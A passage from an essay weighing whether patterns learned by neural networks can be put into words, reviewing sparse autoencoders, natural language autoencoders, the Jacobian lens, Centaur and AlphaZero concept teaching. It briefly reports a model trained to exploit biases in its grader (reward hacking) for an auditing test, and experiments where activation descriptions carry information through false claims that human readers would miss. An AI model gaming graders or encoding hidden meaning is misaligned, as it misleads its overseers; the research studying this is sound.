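The named share of accuracy would be 0.09/0.20, or 45 per cent, but most of the missing accuracy would not be due to the limits of language. Keeping only 20 features loses 0.06, which a longer list might recover. Only the last drop, of 0.03, comes from replacing features with words, and a better description might recover some of that. The 0.02 lost in the first step is harder to judge, because a pattern that doesn't fit the autoencoder's dictionary would disappear there unnoticed.

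Researchers can also check each description separately. Peng and colleagues describe a test in which a language model reads only the description and marks which texts fit it. The description is scored on how well those marks match the feature's real activity. A feature that predicts engagement well would be worth a closer look if every description tried for it scored badly. But researchers have an incentive to drop such features, because they are trying to produce readable hypotheses.

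### Centaur and the search for a strategy

People can sometimes learn how to improve a theory from a network that predicts better than the theory does. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur in *Nature*. It is a large language model that they trained further on more than ten million choices made by about 60,000 people in psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than established psychological models in nearly every experiment.

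In one of these experiments, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from experts who differed in reliability. Another language model proposed that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This strategy predicted the choices less accurately than Centaur did. Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted well and the strategy had not, and found that people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. They replaced the strict order of the two rules with a weighted mixture, and the new strategy fitted the choices about as well as Centaur did.

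A small correction to a rule people already had raised the share of the predictor's accuracy that could be put into words to roughly 100 per cent for this task. The task was simple, though, with only a few ratings per product, and a similar search might fail on something as complex as a conversation.

Critics doubt that Centaur's accuracy reflects an understanding of the tasks. Researchers at Zhejiang University reported that when they replaced an experiment's instructions with an order to choose a particular option, Centaur often kept giving the answers typical of the original experiment. It may therefore rely partly on patterns in how the records are written. That would be a serious problem for anyone who treats Centaur as a model of the mind, but less so for the strategy about product ratings, because anyone can test that strategy against people's choices without using Centaur.

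### What the unnamed remainder could be

When a network still predicts new cases better than every feature people have named, researchers have ordinary explanations to rule out before concluding that people can't put the patterns it uses into words.

A successful predictor may rely on an artefact of its data set. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched collections of text for concepts that tend to occur together. In one large collection, questions and answers tended to occur with software because many of the texts came from Stack Exchange, a site where programmers ask for help. In a set of 5,000 internet comments, offensive language tended to occur with mentions of race, gender and religion. A network trained on those comments might treat any mention of a religion as a sign of abuse, which would work well on similar comments but fail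 on a forum for theologians.

Ludwig and Mullainathan set aside 19,009 cases until a journal had accepted their paper, and their main findings held up on these cases. That is good evidence against overfitting, but every photo came from one county's sheriff, and an artefact can pass a test on new cases from the same source. Trying the network in another county would be a more useful test. If the part of its accuracy that no named feature explains disappeared there, that part probably came from something local.

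The remainder might also consist of many small factors, each easy to name. If 100 features each contributed half a per cent of a network's accuracy, together they would account for half of it, yet people looking at examples would probably notice none of them. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) offers a way to look for such factors, using a sparse autoencoder to measure around 10,000 concepts in each text and testing them all at once. With so many tests, some irrelevant concepts would pass by chance, so he limits the probability that the number of false discoveries reaches a threshold the researcher chooses. Carlson argues that economists often give incomplete explanations because they test only the few concepts they think of.

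With a long list like this, researchers could plot the share of the predictor's success that the named features explain against the number of features. If the share rises from 50 per cent with ten features to 70 with a hundred and 90 with a thousand, what the first ten left unexplained came mostly from many features that each add a little. If it stays at 50 per cent however many features they add, the rest must have some other explanation.

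The network may also be using interactions between named features. For example, grooming might matter a great deal for young men charged with theft and hardly at all for anyone else. A weighted sum of grooming, age, gender and charge would miss most of that. To test for interactions, researchers can give the same named features to a model that handles combinations, such as a set of decision trees, and see whether it predicts as well as the network. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried more flexible ways of relating the known features to the network's predictions and got similar results, which suggests that combinations of those features don't explain much. If the trees did match the network, what the weighted sum missed might still be unwieldy to describe, like the 210 weights for accounts and pairs of accounts, but people could name every part of it.

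Suppose that, in another county, the network still predicts better than a model that can combine thousands of listed features. Researchers could then make pairs of faces that match on every feature named so far and differ only in the predicted chance of jail. They could train people on these pairs, much as others have taught chess experts concepts from a machine. If the trainees learn to pick the right face in new pairs and agree on a description, the pattern had only lacked a name. If they learn to pick the right face but can't agree on a description, the pattern can still be taught. If hundreds of people are still right only 50 per cent of the time after long practice, the pattern may be one that people can't express.

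Even that result could have a more ordinary cause. The morphing method can only show what the image generator can draw, as Ludwig and Mullainathan point out, so the trainees may never have seen the pattern. Matching also gets harder as the list grows, and the study had only 51,751 usable arrests in total.

Planting a known pattern would help to show whether the method was at fault. Jiang and colleagues tested their search this way by hiding ten texts with odd combinations of traits, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Their method found the hidden texts, while a language model that read the texts directly found them only some of the time. Researchers working with faces could plant a subtle but describable pattern that predicts jail about as strongly as the unnamed remainder does, retrain the network, and repeat the exercise with new trainees. If the trainees found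 the planted pattern but still couldn't find the other one, the pictures would be a much less likely reason for the failure.

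## What has been found inside trained models

Another way to look for unnamed patterns is to record a network's activations and try to work out what each part of them represents, as interpretability researchers do. Nearly all the large studies are of language models, which learn from text that people wrote. These models are the most likely to contain human concepts, so researchers' success in naming what they represent is weaker evidence that they could do the same for a network trained on clicks.

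### Sparse autoencoders, step by step

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers holds a list of numbers for every token. A sparse autoencoder rewrites that list as a sum of a few features. The version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 works like this:

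1. *Encode*: subtract a fixed offset from the list, then compute one score for each feature in a large dictionary.
2. *Select*: keep the k highest scores and set all the others to zero.
3. *Decode*: multiply each remaining score by its feature's direction, add up the results, and put the offset back.
4. *Train*: compare the rebuilt list with the original and adjust the weights to shrink the squared difference.

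The autoencoder computes z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)) and reconstructs x as x̂ = W_dec z + b. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², and nobody specifies which features to find. The autoencoder must reuse a limited dictionary on billions of tokens, so directions that recur reduce the error most.

An autoencoder can learn a complete dictionary of named features and still rebuild the stored numbers inaccurately. Suppose one is trained on the earlier model that stored three properties in two numbers, and it learns exactly the right directions for A (posts about football), B (active after midnight) and C (replies to strangers). It scores each property by taking the dot product of its direction with the stored pair, and drops negative scores. For a user with only A, it rebuilds the pair perfectly. A user with A and B has the stored pair (0.5, 0.87) and scores 0.5 on both A and B, so the rebuilt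 pair is (0.25, 0.43), half the length it should be. The squared error is a quarter of the original pair's squared length.

Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder had 16 million features, of which only 7 per cent were "dead", meaning that they never became active in 10 million tokens. An earlier autoencoder by another team had 34 million features, of which about 65 per cent were dead.

### How features get English labels

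Sixteen million features are too many for people to label, so researchers usually have a language model write each feature's label from passages that activate it. As in the test Peng and colleagues describe, a label scores well if a language model can use it to predict where the feature is active.

Such a score can be high even when the label is too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and the label "stop" scored well for it. Suppose that 1,000 passages contain "stop" and the feature is active only in the 50 that contain one of those two phrases. The label's recall is 100 per cent because it covers all 50, but its precision is 5 per cent because it also covers the other 950. Gao and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific.

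They also tried a kind of explanation that takes less compute, made of short token patterns with gaps. The patterns had a precision of 97 per cent and a recall of 56 per cent for one feature, but 6 and 5 per cent for another. The second feature may still have a simple meaning, because many concepts, such as irony, don't follow any fixed pattern of words.

A good label score doesn't prove that a feature does anything useful in the model either. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) found that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights got label scores similar to those for trained networks. A random network still preserves some of the structure of its input text, which a labelling program can describe. To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and check whether the output changes.

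In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so a dictionary of sparse features cannot be checked against one. They therefore tested whether sparse features improve practical classifiers on 113 tasks. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and then measured it on fresh data. Sparse features did best on validation data in 14 tasks, but including them among the available methods made average performance on the fresh data slightly worse. Peng and colleagues later tried to explain these disappointing results.

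The labels did help the researchers find some faults. One classifier used eight features to detect the phrase "living room", and it did badly when the researchers changed the language of the sentences. Another model, using only the features' labels, ranked "mentions of living rooms" as the most relevant and a feature about objects in scientific experiments as the least. The classifier generalised better when it used only the top-ranked feature.

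### What the reconstruction leaves out

To test whether the information their autoencoder missed matters, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the rest of the model run. GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Prediction error falls slowly as computing power grows, so that result doesn't mean people have described a tenth of GPT-4. If a tenfold increase in computing power cut error by 11 per cent, the reconstruction would have raised GPT-4's error by about 12 per cent. The same autoencoder scored 98.2 per cent on another common measure, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting all the activations to zero. Zeroing them damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

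A bigger dictionary probably wouldn't capture everything. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of autoencoders of different sizes. The formula implies that, with 32 features active at a time, a dictionary of 16 million features leaves about 30 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's activations unexplained, and an unlimited number would still leave about 20 per cent. The 20 per cent figure is a long extrapolation, but the formula fitted much better when it included some error that remains however many features are added.

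Gao and colleagues suggest that this remainder could be noise, or structure that a sum of features can't represent. Some of it could also be familiar features represented at the wrong strength, as with the football fan who posts after midnight. The inexpressibility premise would be supported only by structure that improves the model's predictions and that people can't put into words, and the size of the remainder doesn't show how much of it is structure of this kind.

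The dictionary also varies between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. In one case, autoencoders with 131,000 features shared only about 30 per cent of them. A feature that nobody can name may therefore be an accident of one training run, so researchers should check that it appears in several dictionaries before they treat it as one of the model's concepts.

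### Models that describe activations in sentences

A newer method produces a paragraph instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the first copy when the second rebuilds the activation accurately. As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so researchers can't check the description directly. (Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models.)

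Without preparation, the first copy writes nonsense. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on a Claude model's summaries of text snippets. The rebuilt activations accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance after this stage and 60 to 80 per cent after the main training.

This appears to be strong evidence against the premise that the patterns cannot be put into words, since most of the variation could be recovered from a few paragraphs of English. To test whether the two copies had instead learned a code that human readers would miss, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so little of the information depended on exact wording or order.

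They also tested descriptions by editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words such as "carrots", and rebuilt an activation from each version. When they added the difference between the two to the model's own activation, about half of the completions changed as intended. This shows that the description captured something the model uses, though the edit didn't always produce a sensible line.

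In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples. They then found examples where someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

Individual claims in the descriptions are often false. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports accuracy for Opus 4.6 of 64 per cent for claims about themes, 28 per cent for named entities and 24 per cent for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims recur more often than false ones in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and that deleting true claims harms reconstruction more. Both differences hold on average, and the second is unreliable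 for any single claim.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also reports a more worrying experiment on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained one pair of copies of the model from ordinary summaries and another from deliberately false ones. The first pair recovered 70 per cent of the variance and the second 68 per cent. Yet a language model that graded the second pair's claims found 99.3 per cent of them implausible. Even in the first pair, only 7.6 per cent of claims were plausible after the main training, down from 21 per cent before it.

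This may be partly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A pair trained using only the paragraph about the last word recovered 67 per cent of the variance. False claims may also carry information consistently. If descriptions of cookery texts always mentioned Portuguese fishing, the second copy could learn to read "Portuguese fishing" as cookery, and a French translation would preserve the code.

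So the 60 to 80 per cent doesn't measure how much people can understand. A fairer test would remove every claim that a reader could disprove from the original text, then measure how well the remaining claims rebuild the activation. Claims about the model's own processing would still remain, because nobody can check them against the text. The small model's results may also not hold for Opus 4.6, whose descriptions were much more accurate.

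Other researchers train *activation oracles*, which answer questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. A question can prompt a plausible guess, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording it could raise or lower scores by 10 per cent. Free description also has an advantage over a fixed dictionary of sparse features. In one test, researchers trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the system that graded its answers, which gave it odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. Automated auditors then had to find out why it had these habits. Sparse features pointed to individual habits, while free descriptions sometimes included the common cause.

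### What a model is ready to put into words

A language model represents many things that it isn't about to mention. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of its activations that it could readily put into words, using a method they call the *Jacobian lens*. The method works in three steps:

1. Calculate how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would change the final layer's activations, for the same token and later ones.
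2. Average these effects over many positions in 1,000 texts.
3. Convert the average into effects on the score of each token the model can output.

This gives one direction per token at each layer. Averaging matters because one direction might raise the score of "spider" by 3 in one text and do nothing in the other 999, for an average of 0.003. Another might raise it by 0.2 in nearly all of them. The lens favours the second direction because it makes the model more likely to output "spider" in general.

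The J-space is the set of activations that can be made by adding together a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues made a vector for each of many concepts by taking the model's activation when asked about the concept and subtracting its average activation for other concepts. A median of only 6 to 7 per cent of a concept vector's variance lay in the J-space. Variance is proportional to squared length, so the part of the vector in the J-space is still about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

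To find out what this small part does, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced part of the representation of its choice with the matching part of another item's, scaling every change to the same size. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials when they swapped the J-space part, 5 per cent when they swapped the rest of the concept vector, and 88 per cent when they swapped the lens directions themselves.

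This result is partly built into the method, which selects directions for their effect on the model's output. A test of unspoken reasoning is more surprising. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in the J-space, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 90 such two-step questions, swapping the J-space part of the middle step changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest of the middle step did so in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers held the J-space part fixed.

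The other 90 per cent of a model's activations may still represent things that people can put into words. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model produced an adjective, "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" did not appear among the lens's top ten tokens anywhere in the passage. When they asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions. The model used the property in both cases, so the lens can miss a property that has an ordinary name.

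The result was similar for line lengths. The model could continue a text and break the lines in roughly the right place while no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where it broke lines. A character count is easy to describe, even when the model isn't set up to report it.

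Sparse autoencoder features support the same conclusion, since those outside the J-space mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping. None of this evidence shows that humans have a name for everything outside the J-space. The researchers could test for adjectives and line lengths only because they already had those concepts.

The lens can also fail to name things that people can name easily. It has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection", a type of attack on language models, shows up as two separate words. At some positions, Gurnee and colleagues couldn't make sense of the top tokens. They don't know whether these readings are noise, concepts that need more than one token, or real content that they failed to recognise. Unrecognised content would be the most relevant to inexpressibility, but they haven't measured how common these uninterpretable readings are.

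### The comparison with human awareness

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with the *global workspace*, a theory of human consciousness in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes in the brain at once. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed a version of that theory, responded in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They see many parallels, including the J-space's small capacity and the way routine information enters it only when a task requires it. They also stress the differences, such as Claude's lack of a body and of a lasting memory for events.

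Their comparison helps explain why being unable to report a process doesn't make it impossible to put into words. People can't report how their brains keep them upright or parse a sentence, but scientists can study both processes from outside and describe parts of them in ordinary scientific terms. Researchers may be able to study a model's unreported processing in the same way, and they can intervene in a model far more freely than in a brain.

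Dehaene and Naccache also point out that people's reports about their own thinking can be wrong, and that earlier work found something similar in a language model. When asked how it had added two numbers, the model gave an answer that had little to do with how it had added them. So a model's explanation of how it made a forecast would need checking, even if it were fluent.

Dehaene and Naccache doubted the estimate that the J-space holds about 25 concepts, since several tokens can describe one thing. Later analyses by Gurnee's team found about six unrelated items across all layers, and only one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache had discussed drafts with the team and suggested experiments, so their commentary is expert but not wholly independent. A pattern could be easy or impossible to describe whether or not the J-space makes a model conscious.

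### Whether machines and people arrive at the same concepts

If any good predictor ends up with roughly the same concepts, a network trained on social data should be largely readable. John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021) gives a reason to expect such shared concepts. Most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away from it. For example, the exact positions of the molecules in a gas soon stop mattering, but its temperature and pressure still matter. A wide range of minds would then learn the same summaries because they are useful.

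In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that networks are converging on similar representations, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They compared image models with language models by checking whether pictures that were nearest neighbours in an image model had captions that were nearest neighbours in a language model. The overlap grew as the language models improved, but it reached only about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical neighbours. The researchers leave open whether the gap is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

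A later test found more agreement among models that all read text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated embeddings from one text model's space to another's without any examples of the same text in both. This would be very hard if the two spaces had unrelated shapes. Gurnee and colleagues saw convergence across languages in one model. When the model gave the opposite of the Chinese word for "small", the English word "big" appeared in the lens during processing, and replacing "big" with "long" changed the Chinese answer to match.

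Agreement between models doesn't show that they agree with people. Text models all learn from human writing, and captions describe what people notice in pictures. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared language models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models grouped items into broad categories much as people do, but were poor at capturing how typical people consider each item, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. In the paper's analysis, the models compress information more aggressively, while people keep distinctions that take more information to store.

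That is evidence against full convergence, but it is little evidence that models have alien concepts. A model that places robins and penguins at the wrong distances from "bird" has a slightly different concept of a bird, and Shani and colleagues described the difference in plain English.

Image recognition provides a stronger case. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues altered small photos in ten classes so slightly that people would barely notice, but enough to make a trained network assign each one to a wrong class. They then relabelled each photo with that wrong class, so the labels looked mistaken to a person, such as a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these photos and tested it on ordinary photos with correct labels.

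When the researchers picked the wrong classes at random, the fresh network was right about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In a stricter version, they replaced each class with the next one on the list, so what people could see in a photo consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network was still right about 44 per cent of the time. It must have learned from the faint patterns, which therefore help to predict the class of real photos. The researchers call them *non-robust features* because tiny changes to an image can reverse them.

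This is some of the best evidence in any field that networks capture predictive regularities that people miss. Different networks also tend to learn similar non-robust features, so they can converge on patterns that people don't use. The evidence that people can't put these patterns into words is weaker. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of slightly altered photos and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the photo altered towards "cat" more often than chance. They may have been somewhat sensitive to these patterns without being able to say what they were responding to.

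Social data may not contain equally useful patterns of this kind. A photo has thousands of precisely measured pixels, and classifying it doesn't change its class. But records of scrolling and pausing are also detailed, and may contain faint timing patterns that an analyst would never think to look for.

### Models trained on what people do

The methods that work best on language models depend on language. The Jacobian lens requires a vocabulary of output tokens, but X's ranking model has fifteen actions instead. The lens would therefore produce at most fifteen directions for that model, such as one for "reply" and one for "block". The small version that X released has 256 numbers per embedding, so at least 241 independent directions would get no label, whether or not words could describe them.

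Gurnee and colleagues suggest that language models may use wordlike representations because they take in and produce words. They predict that models that also generate images might develop a visual counterpart. By the same reasoning, a network that takes in and produces actions might organise its processing around actions and rely less on representations that correspond to words. This is only a conjecture, but it is a reason not to assume that results from Claude apply to a feed-ranking model.

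Natural language autoencoders would be hard to transfer too. Their two halves start as copies of the model under study, and a copy of a ranking model can't produce text. Researchers could train a separate language model to describe the ranking model's activations, but they would first need some descriptions of what a user's embedding represents. The experiment with false summaries suggests that the choice of those descriptions would matter a lot.

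Sparse autoencoders can be used on models that don't process language, and several teams have applied them to recommenders. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (Klenitskiy, Polev and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained on a transformer that predicts which item a user will choose next. The autoencoder's features were easier to interpret than the transformer's individual units, and changing those features altered the recommendations.

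In *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder to preserve a recommender's predictions as well as its user and item embeddings. Unlike a language model, a recommender stores users and items separately and makes its prediction by combining the two. An autoencoder could rebuild both embeddings fairly accurately and still lose the small differences that decide which item a user prefers. The features they found included genre, popularity and trends over time.

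The recommender had learned these familiar concepts from people's choices. Hinton's family-tree network gave a similar result, but on data he had invented, so the new evidence is stronger. It is still limited, because films and songs come with genre labels that make a matching feature easy to recognise. Researchers looking for clear examples would probably overlook a feature that tracked some unnamed habit of viewers, because it would have no label to match.

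Researchers could look for such features in X's small released model. They could train several sparse autoencoders to preserve the model's forecasts, keep only the features that appear in most of the autoencoders, and delete each feature in turn to see which forecasts get worse. They could then show people the posts and user histories that most activate each feature whose deletion made forecasts worse, including features that language models had failed to label accurately.

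## Whether people can learn concepts from machines

People may be able to learn a pattern that nobody can describe today. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect the case for optimism to rest on existence proofs, since other people should be able to understand a good explanation of a network once somebody has found it, by whatever means. The best attempts at such a proof come from board games, where machines play far better than the people who might learn from them.

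### New concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still read many human chess concepts from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They released a first version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, in 2023.

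AlphaZero chooses a move by combining its network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. The search records the line of play it selected and worse lines it rejected. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept behind the selected line would be a direction in the network's activations. They looked for a vector whose dot product with the activations is higher at every step of the selected line than at the same step of the worse ones. Of the vectors that met this condition, they chose the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute value, which leaves most entries at zero. Finding this vector is a convex optimisation problem, which computers solve reliably.

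Suppose the activations consist of only two numbers. At one step, the first number is 2 higher in the better line and the second is 1 lower. At the next step, the first is 1 higher and the second is 0.5 higher. The smallest vector that gives the better line a lead of at least 1 at both steps is (1, 0), so the concept depends only on the first number.

To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, Schut and colleagues used positions where two versions of it disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, so it would be expected to take about 61 per cent of the points in a match between them.

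The researchers then kept only the candidates that they could teach to an AI student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions exemplifying a concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. In the cases they show, it improved more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

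The researchers then filtered the remaining concepts for novelty. They tried to rebuild each concept's vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's representation of its own games, and then from those in its representation of grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters. "Novel" here means missing from the games people had played, but a grandmaster may have considered an idea without ever playing it.

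### Four grandmasters

The four grandmasters had all won world championship titles. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

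| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last change as 6 points, which would be right for 7 of 16.) Together, the grandmasters went from 25 to 47 per cent.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Any chess player can follow that explanation, but the puzzle's connection to another for the same concept, in which White makes a quiet queen move to prepare an unusual pawn sacrifice, is harder to see.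 Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims while improving the placement of the pieces, but they warn that this may not capture the whole idea. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. If that was more than luck, people can start to learn a concept before anyone has described it well.

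Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but this spread of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, which is decent evidence but much weaker than the paper's standard error would imply.

The five concepts without a gain are poor evidence that some concepts were too hard. With only four puzzles per concept, about five of the 13 would have shown no gain even if the chance of solving a puzzle had risen from 25 to 47 per cent for every concept.

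The study also had no control group for the grandmasters, but it did compare its AI students with students trained on random positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves in general, though they think players this experienced already do so. A second group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped to show whether the lesson had this effect.

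Eight out of 13 also can't serve as an estimate of how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers had selected concepts for teachability. The rule for choosing a student eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts, and many of those may have been ones that earlier snapshots already knew. But concepts that even a near-copy of AlphaZero couldn't learn from examples would not have reached the grandmasters either, and those are the first ones that anyone who believes in alien concepts would want to examine. The search also covered only concepts that correspond to a single direction.

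### Larger groups of learners

Evidence from Go covers many more people. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues that found human players improved after AlphaGo's success. But players can copy a strong move without knowing why it works, so better play doesn't prove that they learned a concept.

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,155 people chose routes through networks of links that added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach links worth 400 points each. People played in populations of five generations, and each generation after the first learned by watching players from the one before. In 15 populations, the first generation included three machine players that had found the strategy. The other 15 populations,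 the control group, had only people.

One of the 600 people in the human-only populations found the strategy unaided. In all 15 mixed populations, people learned it from the machines, and in nine of those populations they kept it through every later generation. Brinkmann and colleagues asked players to write down their approach. In the mixed populations, about 30 to 50 per cent of players in each later generation mentioned accepting losses. Nobody passed these notes on, so the players had learned this by watching.

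This is strong evidence that people can learn and preserve something they would almost never discover themselves. But the strategy, like the rule about an odd number of accounts, was hard to find and easy to state in a short, ordinary sentence ("take losses early to reach the big rewards"). The result therefore doesn't show whether people could learn a pattern that can't be stated that way.

### Outside familiar positions

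A concept learned from ordinary chess games may not apply outside them. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. The rules stay nearly the same, but memorised openings become useless. The study examined familiar human concepts in a different network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. It did not involve teaching people.

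Lomasov and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's activations, to detect six concepts such as control of the centre. When they trained the probes on ordinary chess positions and tested them on 240 Chess960 positions, accuracy fell for every concept. They report a drop of 10 to 20 per cent, but their results show falls of between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points, averaging about 7.6. The accuracy of the best probe for knight outposts (strong advanced squares for a knight) fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent. If guessing would score 50 per cent, that probe kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing.

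Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. The network plays much worse at Chess960, which supports their conclusion. But the probes had also been trained only on ordinary positions, so part of the drop could be due to a fault in the probes. Training the probes on Chess960 positions alone didn't solve the problem, perhaps because there were only 40 for each concept.

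The probes also did worse in deeper layers, where their scores fell from around 80–85 per cent to 50–65 per cent. The paper calls the deeper representations "alien". That goes too far, because failing to find six human concepts in a layer doesn't show what the layer represents or whether people could learn it.

The final puzzles came from the same pool as the lessons. Testing the grandmasters on Chess960 positions would help show whether they had learned a general idea or a feel for certain set-ups.

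### Teaching a model a new word

Language models make another approach possible, which is to give a concept a name and ask the model what the name means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, did this with Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model:

1. Add a new word to the model's vocabulary, with an embedding copied from an unrelated word.
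2. Collect answers that share some property, such as being one sentence long, and put a request like "Give me a ~concept answer" in front of each.
3. Train only the new word's embedding until the request produces such answers. The rest of the model stays fixed.
4. Ask the model to describe the new word in English, which the researchers call self-verbalisation.
5. Replace the new word in the request with the description and see whether the answers still have the property.

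They call the last step plug-in evaluation, and they score a description by how much it closes the gap between the model's ordinary answers and the training answers. Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training answers averaged 1.2, so a description that brought the average down to 22 would close about half of the gap.

| Property of the answers | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
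|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Uses "like" often | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refuses to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Surprisingly, the model could describe the properties even though the training data never did. For the word trained on wrong answers, one description mentioned "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about this work, notes that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can do this.

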